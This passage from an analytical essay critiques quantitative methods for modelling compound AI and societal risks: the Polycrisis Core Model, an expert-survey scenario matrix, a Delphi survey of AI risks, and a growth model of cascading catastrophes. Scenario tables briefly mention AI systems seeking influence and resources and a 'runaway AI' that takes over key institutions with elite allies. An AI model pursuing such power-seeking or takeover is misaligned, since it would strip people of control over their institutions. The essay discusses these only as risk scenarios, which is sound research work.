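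With Covid, the trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread. The stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast global transport and the poor condition of many hospitals. Lawrence and colleagues think health systems have since returned to their old equilibrium with worse stresses, including exhausted staff and misinformation about vaccines. They also criticise leaders who focus on triggers, such as those who blamed Canada's record wildfires of 2023 on lightning and campfires.

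The account fits the autumn of 2026 quite well. The thin staffing of shared software was a stress, and the release of details about the two PHP flaws was a trigger. Lawrence and colleagues also list five general weaknesses of complex systems. One is homogenisation, in which similar parts all fail in the same way, as can happen with the web's dependence on PHP. Another is the dispersion of power, in which small groups gain the means to disrupt whole societies, for example through cheap attacking agents.

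A moderate AI failure can be a stress, such as a wave of fraud that lasts for years, or a trigger, such as a single outage. The Polycrisis Core Model includes only lasting states, so it can show where a world under stress would settle, but not whether a single event would push it there.

### Which stresses an AI study could use

The Cascade Institute published a preliminary list of twelve global stresses, the last of which was the spread of large language models. The 2025 report lists fourteen, adding toxicity and economic inequality and widening the language model entry to AI in general. The AI entry covers lost jobs, cyberattacks, misinformation, arms races, and demand for energy and water, and the report links AI to six of nine global systems.

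A study of AI failures couldn't use that entry as a stressor, because it contains the failures. Six others are mostly physical or biological: climate heating, ecological degradation, toxicity, diseases from animals, industrial food production and the changing energy supply. These can strain a society too, but they work better as sources of shocks. The remaining seven fit the definition of a societal stressor:

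| Stress | How it weakens the ability to cope | Counterpart in the Polycrisis Core Model |
|---|---|---|
| Political-institutional decay | governments become less able and less willing to solve shared problems | polity type, in part |
| Ideological fragmentation and polarisation | people distrust one another and no longer agree on facts | none |
| Economic inequality | people lose trust in institutions that seem to serve a few | inequality |
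| Economic headwinds | debt and trade barriers hold back growth | economy |
| Financial interconnectedness | a local failure spreads through the financial system | none |
| Demographic divergence | ageing countries have fewer workers, and poorer ones have many young people without prospects | none |
| Geopolitical transition | states spend more on arms and cooperate less | world order |

Polarisation is the most serious omission from the model. Lawrence and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 30% of people think most others can be trusted, and they argue that polarisation makes it harder for leaders to govern. Three of Bales's four mechanisms involve some form of this damage.

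The stresses also overlap with AI, since the report lists polarisation and inequality among the things AI makes worse. An analyst who scores "polarisation caused by AI" as a stressor and "AI-made propaganda" as a failure would count one effect twice. It is safer to define the stressor by its level, such as low public trust, whatever the cause.

Nine of the fourteen stresses affect social order and governance. Only the economy is affected by more, with twelve. This fits Bales's idea that many harms reduce the capacity to respond. But Lawrence and colleagues point out that such counts measure how widely the stresses reach, not how severe they are.

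### An end date that moves

The August 2025 synopsis describes "three distinct, probable outcomes for humanity in 2040", and the scores estimate influences in that year. In version 3.0, a system can take any of its states between now and 2100. By August 2026 the scenarios described the middle of the century. The climate states have always referred to warming by 2100. Because its date is so flexible, the forecast is hard to disprove.

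The matrix also has only one set of influences, those the team imagined for 2040. A world that reaches Hope's basin that year would presumably need years or decades to settle, and the calculation assumes that the influences don't change in that time. This assumption seems unlikely to hold, especially for technology.

Homer-Dixon's defence is that the steps between scenarios are an analogue of time, not a timetable. According to the webinar account, modelling the timing of eleven linked systems would also require even less certain judgements about how fast each one changes. This is a fair point, and Zhao's proposal to fill in a separate matrix for each period would require another 1,832 scores per matrix.

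When only one system changes at a time, the calculation gives the order in which the systems would change between today's world and Deterioration. As an easier test, the team could publish this order now and compare it with events over the next few years.

### Whether the links are real

Some critics doubt the idea of a polycrisis. They suspect that people see connections between crises that are only weakly related, and that one response often solves several problems. Some of them call such responses "polysolutions". In a passage reproduced on the website Resilience, Daniel Drezner quotes the economist Noah Smith, who says that the world's economy and politics are "full of mechanisms that push back against shocks". Drezner adds that worries about supply chains and inflation had already eased. The Resilience writer objects that such short-term relief is weak evidence about ecological limits.

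In *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, the political scientist Drezner is slightly more sympathetic to the concept than other sceptics, because its supporters are at least trying to describe how an interconnected world might fail. The historian Harold James (2024) argues that periods of polycrisis are nothing new and tend to produce innovations that leave people richer and safer. Ang (2024) criticises experts who draw "fancy diagrams depicting how the world could collapse", and proposes the term "polytunity" for the chance to rethink economic development.

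Some of this criticism stems from the Institute's definition. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* (2025) reports that the Institute's researchers apply the word "polycrisis" to global crises that significantly degrade humanity's prospects. This excludes entangled crises that push people into useful reforms, much as Bales considers only futures that go badly wrong. Some critics call the word a fad. Lawrence replies in *Polycrisis* that the present situation is unprecedented enough to need a new perspective and that established concepts won't suffice.

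The model answers critics of polycrisis writing better than the definition does. The criticism that polycrisis writers overlook shared solutions doesn't apply to it, because its scores can be negative as well as positive, so one system can dampen trouble in another, and Hope is a set of improvements that sustain each other. Critics also say these writers see too many links, which might still be true of the model because the people who scored the links work in a programme that exists to study entanglement.

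In *Capitalism and the Polycrisis*, Palley (2026) attributes the crises to one underlying cause, free-market capitalism. If that is right, inequality, fossil fuel use and political decay could rise together without affecting one another much, and a panel could easily mistake this pattern for mutual influence. A panel could make the same mistake about AI if rapid deployment caused both fraud and job losses.

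The Institute has invited outsiders to enter their own scores, so a sceptic such as Drezner could fill in the matrix. Each 0 removes an influence that could make a scenario inconsistent, so a matrix of zeros would make all 4,050,000 scenarios consistent. If a sceptic's scores left thousands of consistent scenarios, the team's result of 11 would reflect how strongly the team already believed that the systems are connected.

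## An expert survey turned into a matrix of AI futures

The Polycrisis Core Model has no separate system for AI, so it can't represent different kinds of AI failure separately. By contrast, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), three researchers with ties to the US National Intelligence University, described the future of AI in 14 dimensions. For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, which the journal *Futures* published in August 2023, they surveyed experts and combined the answers in a matrix. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite the study as an application of cross-impact analysis to AI. The matrix resembles one because each of its hundreds of cells combines two developments, but no respondent judged any of those combinations.

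### Fourteen dimensions, rated one condition at a time

Six of the dimensions concern the technology: how capable AI becomes, how quickly it gets there, how widely it spreads, which research approach leads to it, what speeds it up, and when advanced AI arrives. Three concern risk and rivalry, and five concern control, including international governance and companies' safety standards. Each dimension has three or four *conditions*, the equivalent of a descriptor's states. Race dynamics, for instance, can take the form of cooperation, isolation, monopolisation by large companies, or an arms race.

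The paper reports 47 conditions, but its table contains 46, with four in each of four dimensions and three in each of the other ten. Choosing one condition per dimension gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

Kilian and colleagues asked experts how likely each condition was, and how much impact it would have on society and security if it occurred. They approached universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to assess. Respondents with only basic knowledge gave erratic ratings, while those of more experienced respondents were closer to the average.

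| Condition | Impact (of 100) | Likelihood (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff: AI passes from human level to far beyond it within days | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems that seek influence and resources | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Misuse is the dominant risk | 71 | 62 |
| System failures are the dominant risk | 68 | 74 |
| Structural harm is the dominant risk | 58 | 61 |
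| The US or western Europe gets there first | 20 | 78 |
| International cooperation | 13 | 37 |

The three "dominant risk" rows are the closest the grid comes to moderate AI failures, but each combination includes only one of them. The grid therefore can't represent a wave of AI-assisted attacks that coincides with failing AI in hospitals. Its only societal stressors are weak governance and rivalry between states or companies. It leaves out public trust, unemployment, government capacity, pandemics and financial crashes.

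The paper often quotes the likelihoods as percentages, but they aren't probabilities. The three options for when advanced AI arrives (in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or later) cover every possibility if "later" includes never, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Their ratings, 42, 66 and 43, add up to 151. The ratings show little more than which period the respondents found most plausible.

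### What the original method asks

Kilian and colleagues describe their procedure as a variation on *general morphological analysis* (GMA). The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered GMA for problems that are hard to measure, and analysts later computerised it for policy and planning (Ritchey 2002, *General Morphological Analysis*). A small group lists the dimensions of a problem and the conditions each can take, then crosses out every pair of conditions that could not hold in the same world. A computer then lists the combinations that contain no crossed-out pair.

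This pairwise step is called the *cross-consistency assessment*. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, adds that it tests whether the group's concepts are clear, since people can't say whether two vague conditions are compatible. The surviving combinations form a model in which the group can fix one condition and have the computer show which other conditions are still compatible with it.

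A group may cross out a pair because the two conditions contradict each other by definition, because experience makes the combination highly implausible, or because the group finds it unacceptable. Ritchey advises using this last reason with care and labeling it clearly. According to his 2022 overview, also titled *General Morphological Analysis*, the step typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

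In the AI grid, the pairing of "low capability" with "fast takeoff" is an obvious candidate for removal. "Low capability" means that AI stays roughly as able as it was in 2022, and "fast takeoff" means that a human-level system becomes superintelligent in minutes, hours or days. Crossing out this pair would remove a sixteenth of the grid, or 944,784 combinations.

GMA is coarser than cross-impact analysis because it classifies each pair of conditions only as possible or impossible. Two unrelated conditions therefore look the same as two that strongly reinforce each other. GMA could show that frequent fraud and low trust can coexist, but not that fraud makes low trust more likely. Still, somebody has to consider each of the grid's 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions.

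Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones, which is more than the 981 they could have started with. They likely also counted three extra superintelligence scenarios, which the paper's appendix defines and the later network analysis includes. Adding these as a fifteenth dimension gives 49 conditions and 1,119 cross-dimension pairs, one short of the published figure. If this is what happened, they removed only the pairs within a single dimension and kept the pairing of low capability with fast takeoff. The paper's one example of a removed pair, a condition matched with itself, fits this explanation.

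### Averages in place of judgements

To fill a cell, Kilian and colleagues averaged the two conditions' ratings:

impact of A with B = (impact of A + impact of B) / 2

and likewise for likelihood. A fast takeoff has an impact of 88 and a likelihood of 45, and an arms race has 86 and 67. Together they get 87 and 56. An arms race therefore makes a fast takeoff slightly *less* harmful and considerably more likely.

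Neither result makes sense. If the ratings are probabilities, the pair's probability can be at most 45%, and would be 30% if the two were independent. Fischhoff's subjects often made the mistake of rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts, and the formula produces the same error whenever the two likelihoods differ. It would give the contradictory pair of low capability and fast takeoff a likelihood of 36.

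The averaged impact matters more for anyone worried about combinations. Bales's INTERACTION claim requires two developments together to do much more harm than the sum of their separate harms. An average can't exceed the larger of its two inputs, so this matrix can't represent such a pair, whatever the respondents believed.

Some respondents objected that several dimensions depended on one another. Kilian and colleagues told them to rate each condition independently, because the analysis would deal with the interdependencies separately. The survey therefore didn't collect respondents' views on how, for example, a new research paradigm might affect an arms race, though they were the people best placed to judge this.

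### What the correlations measure

In the separate analysis, Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings within each dimension and calculated the correlations between dimensions. Correlations run from −1 (one quantity rises as the other falls) to 1 (they rise and fall in step). The highest, 0.994, was between the dominant risk and the main technical safety problem. The correlation between race dynamics and the identity of the developer was 0.993, and the correlation between international governance and the factors that accelerate AI was −0.9. Kilian and colleagues conclude that rapid progress in one area, such as a new AI paradigm, can influence safety practices, race dynamics and overall risk.

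Race dynamics must take one of four forms, so a respondent whose likelihoods obeyed the laws of probability would give them a total of 100 and an average of 25, whatever that person thought about arms races. Respondents' averages can differ only because some people give higher numbers than others. A high correlation between two dimensions' average likelihoods may therefore show only that some respondents give higher numbers throughout.

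The correlations between individual conditions have a different problem, which an invented example shows. Four people rate the likelihood of an arms race and of weak governance:

| Respondent | Arms race | Weak governance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 90 |

The correlation is 1, yet all four might think that an arms race has no effect on governance and differ only in how pessimistic they are. Conversely, if everyone had answered 60 and 30, the ratings would show no correlation, even if each of them was sure that an arms race would double the chance of weak governance.

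The numbers still carry some information. Suppose an analyst trusts the four respondents equally. Even if each respondent treats the two developments as independent, the average of their joint probabilities is 35%, while multiplying their average ratings gives 30%. An arms race would suggest that the gloomier respondents were right, which would give the analyst reason to expect weak governance too. But this doesn't show that either development causes the other, so a government couldn't infer from it whether preventing an arms race had improved governance.

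The paper also doesn't state which observations it correlated. If they were the survey's respondents, a correlation of 0.994 between answers to different questions would be astonishingly high. Correlations that high are common when they are calculated from only a few averages. Three pairs of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve will have a correlation above 0.99 or below -0.99 about 9% of the time. Fourteen dimensions make 91 pairs, so at that rate chance alone would produce about eight such correlations.

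Kilian and colleagues next drew a network that linked strongly correlated conditions, and an algorithm split it into two communities. One leans towards a fast takeoff and centralised control, and the other towards slower or more widely distributed progress. Judging by the published ratings, the algorithm appears to have simply sorted the conditions into alarming and reassuring ones. Every listed member of the first community has an average impact of at least 53, and every listed member of the second has at most 56, leaving aside the superintelligence scenarios, which have no published ratings. The result resembles the "bipolar" lists of cross-impact balance, except that it didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about how the conditions are linked.

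### Four futures, sorted by score

Kilian and colleagues grouped the averaged pairs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that sorts points with similar values into a number of groups the user chooses. They chose four groups, assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest, and wrote a scenario for each group.

| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
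| Balancing Act | countries turn inward, progress is slow, and capable AI spreads through open networks | after about 2062 | low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | a few giant companies compete, and institutions can't keep up | 2042 to 2062 | among the more plausible |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | many limited systems interact and develop new abilities together | 2042 to 2062 | low impact, moderate likelihood |
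| Emergence | a secret programme outside the West achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race | before 2042 | somewhat unlikely, very high impact |

The algorithm compares only scores, so pairs in the same group may have nothing else in common. An arms race alongside strong international safety regimes has an average impact of 50.5 and an average likelihood of 55. A moderate, uncontrolled takeoff with open access to AI scores 50 and 52. The two pairs would almost certainly be in the same group, even though the first describes states that race and inspect each other at the same time and the second involves no racing or inspections.

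The paper describes some of its less intuitive combinations as valuable. In Accelerating Change, for example, the breakthrough comes from giving AI a real or simulated body, and safety standards improve despite the rivalry. A search like this should produce surprising combinations. But with a cross-impact matrix, an analyst could trace the surprise back to particular influences, while here the analyst can trace it only to two averages that happened to be close.

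*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, finds that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved sharply earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. The median in a large expert survey is later, at 2047, but it is 13 years earlier than in the survey's previous edition. An arrival before 2042, which belonged to the unlikely scenario in 2022, is now a common forecast.

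Updating the matrix for this news would show its main weakness again. If the rating for "under 20 years" rose from 42 to 80, every pair containing it would become 19 points more likely, including its pair with a slow takeoff. In a matrix of influences, the same update would instead make a fast takeoff more likely and a slow one less likely.

### Advice to AI companies

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that want to build AI as capable as people. They "strongly recommend" some techniques, including the Delphi method, "recommend" others, and merely "encourage" the rest, including cross-impact analysis.

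They suggest that a company use cross-impact analysis before important decisions, especially releasing a new model. The matrix might include a rival's release, a funding round and the founding of a new competitor, and the company could test how its own release would shift them. They advise starting with in-house experts and existing software, and asking for probabilities rather than scores on a scale. By their account of the method, the survey by Kilian and colleagues isn't a cross-impact analysis, because it didn't collect conditional judgements.

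The two reviewers name three drawbacks. The method is complicated and can take months, they found no empirical studies of its accuracy, and the usual simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. For example, a scenario with a 1 in 10,000 chance per play has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 plays.

The evidence supports a smaller gap between the two grades. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in American mental health care would occur over 30 years. However, Delphi is far easier to run and has a better record on short-term questions.

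Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted, among other things, that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. A judgement like this, about how one event would affect another, fills one cell of a cross-impact matrix. Filling in the rest would take a company's experts more time, though language models might do some of the work, as in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026).

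Researchers who design tools for this kind of assessment have tended to choose simpler methods. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) considers many foresight methods and excludes cross-impact analysis, but keeps Delphi and the futures wheel, in which a group maps the consequences of a change outwards from a centre.

### Loops of trust, power and incentives

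*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later took up the interactions that the survey had missed. It deals with *structural risk*, the harm that comes from the way AI and society shape each other rather than from a single accident or attack. This harm can start with society, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested system, or with the AI system, as when recommendation algorithms polarise voters. Kilian worries most about feedback loops, which can turn "otherwise manageable issues" into lasting ones. Moderate AI failures might combine in much the same way.

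Trust, power and incentives drive the loops. In one example, people distrust the news and cheap tools let anyone produce disinformation. Governments respond with AI-made messages of their own, and people trust the news even less. A diagram links such developments with arrows, each marked plus or minus to show whether the first development increases or decreases the second. These signs add information that SEMA's matrix of zeros and ones lacked. The diagram also includes trust, which the Polycrisis Core Model leaves out.

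But both loops marked in the diagram are reinforcing. Kilian discusses systems that grow stronger under stress, and recommends redundancy and emergency stops, but the diagram has no marked loop in which, say, a scandal leads to better rules. The diagram also doesn't show how strong each effect is, so we can't tell whether a loop would keep growing or fade. If each round of distrust produced half as much new distrust as the last, the total would never exceed twice the initial amount.

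Kilian proposes to measure the pressures with an index covering how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armies integrate it, how policy responds, and how dependent people become on it. Analysts would put each measure on a common scale and calculate a total. Like the averaged pairs, the total doesn't capture interactions, because a given increase in dependence raises it by the same amount whether or not policy has collapsed. Kilian would leave the interactions to simulations in which companies, states and individuals follow set rules. Those rules would also need evidence, because a simulated state that always responds to distrust with more AI will always produce a spiral.

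### Twenty-four risks and no pairs

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest recent survey of AI risks. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes took part, according to MIT's public summary of the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

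Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A $100 billion loss is about 0.1 per cent of annual world output, which exceeds $100 trillion, and is far less than the permanent ruin that Bales means by catastrophe. Some of the experts' catastrophes would therefore be moderate AI failures, painful but absorbable if they came alone, so it is important to know whether they would come alone.

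The experts rated each risk separately. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the joint probability "was not assessed" and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They also list as a limitation that some risks interact, as disinformation does with falling trust in institutions.

The published figures are equally consistent with independent catastrophes and with catastrophes that tend to strike in the same futures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all the catastrophes tended to strike in the same futures, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the likeliest risk. Many would then be far more likely to strike together than if they were independent, so a lower chance of any catastrophe can go with a higher chance of a compound one.

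The survey would still be a good starting point for the method of Salo and colleagues, which needs the probability of each event and a ratio for each pair of events. The survey's 24 risks make 276 pairs, which isn't an unreasonable number for a study that already had to collect about 30 ratings for each risk, covering severity and the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups.

The categories would need revising first because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so a high ratio between those two would partly reflect counting one event twice. Finding judges would be harder, because the experts rated severity only in fields they knew, which left between 34 and 163 people per risk. Judging how AI-assisted fraud affects the quality of government requires knowing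 both fields.

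## AI failure added to climate, biological and financial shocks

Modellers who choose the strength of the interactions themselves do not need to find judges who know two fields at once. Undheim and Ahmad (2024), of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, took this approach in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, which covers five catastrophes between 2025 and 2075. They asked how many disasters would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction. They expressed the damage as lost growth, so their results include the size and timing of the losses.

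### Five catastrophes and nineteen indicators

They began with five stories about the next half-century and estimated what each would do to the world economy if it came alone.

| Scenario | What happens | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and collapse | fusion power starts a boom in 2030, which ends in a crash in 2050 | falls, then probably recovers by 2075 |
| Climate cataclysm | warming passes 2°C in 2040 and heads for 4°C, and a drought in 2055 destroys half of all food production | falls drastically, then recovers by 2075 |
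| Runaway AI | from 2050, AI systems allied with elites take over key institutions | grows faster than before |
| Synthetic biology in the wild | engineered compounds escape from a Swiss laboratory and later from one in Florida | stays on or above its usual path |
| World war | a war in 2055 leads to nuclear winter and mass starvation | falls to a fifth of its 2025 level by 2070 |

To quantify the stories, Undheim and Ahmad chose 19 published indicators and extended their past trends to 2075. Five cover science and technology, such as transistors per chip and the cost of sequencing a genome. Four cover governance, including armed conflicts and military spending. Four cover business (patents, trade, GDP and industrial robots), three cover population, migration and human development, and three cover carbon dioxide, wildlife and adult obesity. They had wanted 64 indicators but couldn't find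 enough data, and corruption was among those they dropped. The paper's title mentions financial markets, but none of the 19 indicators measures debt, bank failures or share prices.

Each catastrophe changes the yearly growth rate of the indicators it affects. A high effect changes the rate by 50%, a medium one by 30% and a low one by up to 10%. World GDP grows by 3.5% a year in the data, so a high negative effect cuts its growth to 1.75% and a medium one to 2.45%. An economy of 100 in 2050 would reach 154 by 2075 with the high effect and 183 with the medium one, compared with 236 without a catastrophe.

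A halved growth rate still leaves the economy growing, so the falls in GDP that Undheim and Ahmad describe for the crash, the drought and the war must come from further assumptions. One, based on the Great Depression, is that a catastrophe's effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. The 80% fall after the war is part of the scenario's story.

### After one catastrophe

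Undheim and Ahmad report that the world would recover from any single catastrophe within about 25 years. This finding offers limited reassurance, partly because two of the five scenarios never reduce GDP below its usual path. In the runaway AI scenario, GDP climbs even as AI systems and their allies take over governments and armed conflicts multiply. A model that measures damage by growth would record a permanent worldwide dictatorship as a boom, although Bales counts it as a catastrophe.

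The recovery from the war is hard to believe. GDP falls to a fifth of its 2025 level by 2070 and barely regains the 2025 level by 2075, which would take growth of 38% a year for five years. Even then, the world would be far poorer than without the war, since an economy growing at 3.5% a year from 2025 would reach 5.6 times its 2025 size by 2075.

### After several

To combine catastrophes, Undheim and Ahmad merged the indicators for each area of society into an index, giving GDP the most weight in the economic index. They ran four combinations: AI with synthetic biology; AI with climate; the economic crash with climate and a crisis of governance; and all five catastrophes together, which they call the "monster" scenario. All four ended in steep decline. The effects were most drastic when several catastrophes struck close together around 2050, after which the world showed no visible recovery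 within 25 years.

The number of catastrophes needed for severe effects depends on how their damage is combined. When the damage was added together, severe effects began only with five to seven coinciding catastrophes. With a "modest interaction effect", three to five were enough to put the world on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone. The paper's conclusion lowers the number again, to two or more. There are only five scenarios, so reaching six or seven must involve counting some events within a scenario, such as the two laboratory leaks, separately.

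Economic decline also falls short of extinction. A fifth of 2025 output is roughly what the world produced around 1970, when 3.7 billion people were alive. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that even the monster scenario doesn't reach extinction, and recommend that later studies model deaths.

### The interaction term

They printed no equation, but their description of the method contains two interactions. The first applies to every combination. Where a single catastrophe usually slows growth, overlapping catastrophes make it negative, with hardly any rebound before 2075. The second applies only to the monster scenario and multiplies the decline:

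growth with all five = m × g, where m is between 1.1 and 1.3

Here g is the negative growth rate that the first interaction has already produced. The paper doesn't give its value, so the calculation below uses an invented rate of −3% a year.

The combination of AI and climate shows what the first interaction contributes. Runaway AI raises growth by 50% from 2050, while the climate cataclysm lowers it by 30%, and by a further 50% when the drought comes. In this example, the drought's effect lasts ten years, as in the pattern from the Great Depression.

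| World economy | Growth a year from 2050 | Level in 2075 (2050 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 3.5% | 236 |
| Climate cataclysm alone | 2.45%, but 0.7% for ten years | 154 |
| Runaway AI alone | 5.25% | 359 |
| Both, with their effects added | 4.2%, but 2.45% for ten years | 236 |
| Overlapping catastrophes, growth reversed | −3% | 47 |
| All five, multiplied by 1.1 | −3.3% | 43 |
| All five, multiplied by 1.3 | −3.9% | 37 |

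Undheim and Ahmad's combination of AI and climate catastrophes ends in the collapse of society. But the separate effects they assigned to the two catastrophes cancel out when added, leaving the world as rich in 2075 as if neither had happened. The decline therefore comes from the rule that growth turns negative, although their story also gives reasons for it, including energy shortages, failed regulation and AI systems that gain access to secure networks.

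The multiplier matters much less than the reversal of growth. At its largest, it lowers the final level from 47 to 37, whereas the reversal lowers it from 236 to 47. Another passage describes the multiplier as an extra 30% weight on the "downward impact". If this means that the total fall is 30% larger, the final level is 31. Output would fall toward zero with or without the multiplier, reaching a hundredth of its 2050 level in about 150 years at −3% a year and in about 115 years at −3.9%.

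The finding that overlapping catastrophes may not be survivable, though single ones are, mostly restates the first interaction. The two researchers set both interactions themselves. They say they adjusted historical patterns for "measured interaction effects", but they cite no measurement for the multiplier or the reversal. They also concede that their results depend somewhat on how they weighted each risk.

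Their project did survey 145 experts on global risks, for *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023). The experts worried most about technology, especially AI combined with biotechnology, but they didn't consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction. If the project had also asked them how much worse a laboratory leak would be in a world with runaway AI, the model would have had at least one interaction based on expert judgment.

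### Interactions that researchers measured or simulated

Economists have measured whether two crises at once do more damage than their sum. Hutchison and Noy (2005), in *How Bad Are Twins?*, studied emerging economies between 1975 and 1997, a period that included 20 "twin crises", in which a currency and a banking system failed together. They estimated an equation of this form:

lost output = a × (currency crisis) + b × (banking crisis) + c × (both at once)

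Each bracket is 1 if the crisis occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the equation also controls for other influences on growth. The interaction, c, is positive if the two crises worsen each other and negative if their damage overlaps. A currency crisis cost 5% to 8% of output over two to four years and a banking crisis 8% to 10%, but c was not reliably different from zero. In an earlier version of the study, Hutchison and Neuberger put the joint loss at 13% to 18%, the sum of the separate losses. With Undheim and Ahmad's multiplier of 1.3, it would have been 17% to 23%.

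This result is not conclusive, because 20 cases may be too few to reveal a modest interaction. The equation also predicted much stronger growth for East Asia in 1998 than occurred, and the countries there had all suffered severe twin crises. Those crises did more damage than their separate effects added together, but the cause may have been panic spreading between neighbouring countries rather than an interaction.

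A simulation can also produce an interaction that nobody entered. Kuhla, Willner and colleagues (2021), in *Ripple resonance amplifies economic welfare loss from weather extremes*, modelled 1.8 million trade links between more than 7,000 regional industries. They ran heatwaves, river floods and tropical cyclones separately and then together, and compared the losses to consumers:

loss together = 1.21 × (sum of the separate losses) + 0.01% of consumption

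The extra 21% comes from rising prices. When a flood closes a supplier, its customers turn to other firms, which charge more because extra output costs more to make. If a cyclone closes a second supplier, the extra demand on the remaining firms doubles, but their price increase more than doubles. The amplification was 16% in the European Union, 17% in the US and 27% in China. Interactions can therefore differ by region, but Undheim and Ahmad apply one multiplier worldwide.

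The multiplier's range of 1.1 to 1.3 includes the simulated figure of 1.21, so its size is at least reasonable for supply shocks. However, the trade simulation produced nothing like the reversal of growth.

Middelanis, Willner and colleagues (2023), in *Stressed economies respond more strongly to climate extremes*, come closest to the case of a moderate failure that meets an existing strain. They simulated the same weather shocks in a healthy economy and in one strained by Covid, calibrating the strain to match the actual GDP of the US and the European Union in 2020 and 2021. Consumers worldwide lost $314 billion to the weather in the healthy economy and $430 billion in the strained one, or 37% more. Losses doubled in the US and almost tripled in China. Factories that normally make up for a flooded competitor had less spare capacity, so shortages pushed prices higher. In a few places, including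 Brazil and the Sahel, the strain reduced the losses.

An analyst could run this simulation with AI failures that stop production, such as a cyberattack on ports or a faulty update that shuts down hospitals. It wouldn't work for failures that mainly damage trust.

The years from 1914 to 1945 are a rough historical comparison for overlapping catastrophes on the scale that Undheim and Ahmad consider. Those years included two world wars, an influenza pandemic that killed tens of millions, and the Great Depression, yet economic historians estimate that world output roughly doubled between 1913 and 1950. Growth slowed, as it usually does after a single catastrophe in the model, and any reversals were brief. However, the fighting largely spared American industry, and no two countries had nuclear arsenals to use against each other. The comparison can't rule out a collapse in 2055, but it is a reason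 to doubt that two or three overlapping disasters would reverse growth for 25 years.

### What a matrix records and what a growth model records

For the Polycrisis Core Model, Homer-Dixon and his team scored each influence separately. Undheim and Ahmad instead applied one rule to every combination of their five catastrophes. The five form ten pairs, or 20 influences if each direction counts separately, which a panel could score in an hour.

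That rule loses detail from their own stories. In the story about AI and synthetic biology, AI helps cure cancers and breed crops that withstand climate change, but later makes a laboratory leak spread faster. Judges filling in a matrix could score the earlier influence as helpful and the later one as harmful.

The growth model gives the size of a loss in money, while cross-impact balance treats a country with low trust the same whether trust is slightly low or has vanished. Unlike a matrix, the growth model also tracks when events happen, so it can distinguish a war five years before a drought from a war five years after it.

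Catastrophes can't easily make one another worse unless they overlap, and the chance of overlap depends on how long their effects last. Suppose two catastrophes start at random dates within a 50-year period. The chance that they overlap is 36% if the effects of each last ten years, and about 4% if they last one year. Neither a cross-impact matrix nor the bounds that Salo and colleagues place on joint probabilities reflects this difference unless the analyst includes duration in the definition of each event.

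Undheim and Ahmad planned to examine the order, closeness and size of the catastrophes, but they published little about order. They found that when enough severe events occurred close together, recovery was badly compromised whatever the sequence. The importance of the years around 2050 may partly reflect the model's end date of 2075, since a crisis in 2070 leaves only five years for the model to record the damage and any recovery.

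Recovery is the most useful thing a growth model could add, but in Undheim and Ahmad's model it is an assumption. They have the world rebound after one catastrophe, as it did after the Great Depression, and only minimally after several. As they point out, governments softened the Depression, so its recovery doesn't show how fast an economy would rebound without intervention. Recovery times also vary widely. In one study they cite, foreign investment took between one and 19 years to return after a war, with an average of 4.5. A better model would make the speed of recovery depend on how much money, staff and trust a society had left, in line with Bales's idea that harms weaken the capacity to respond.

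### If the shocks were small and frequent

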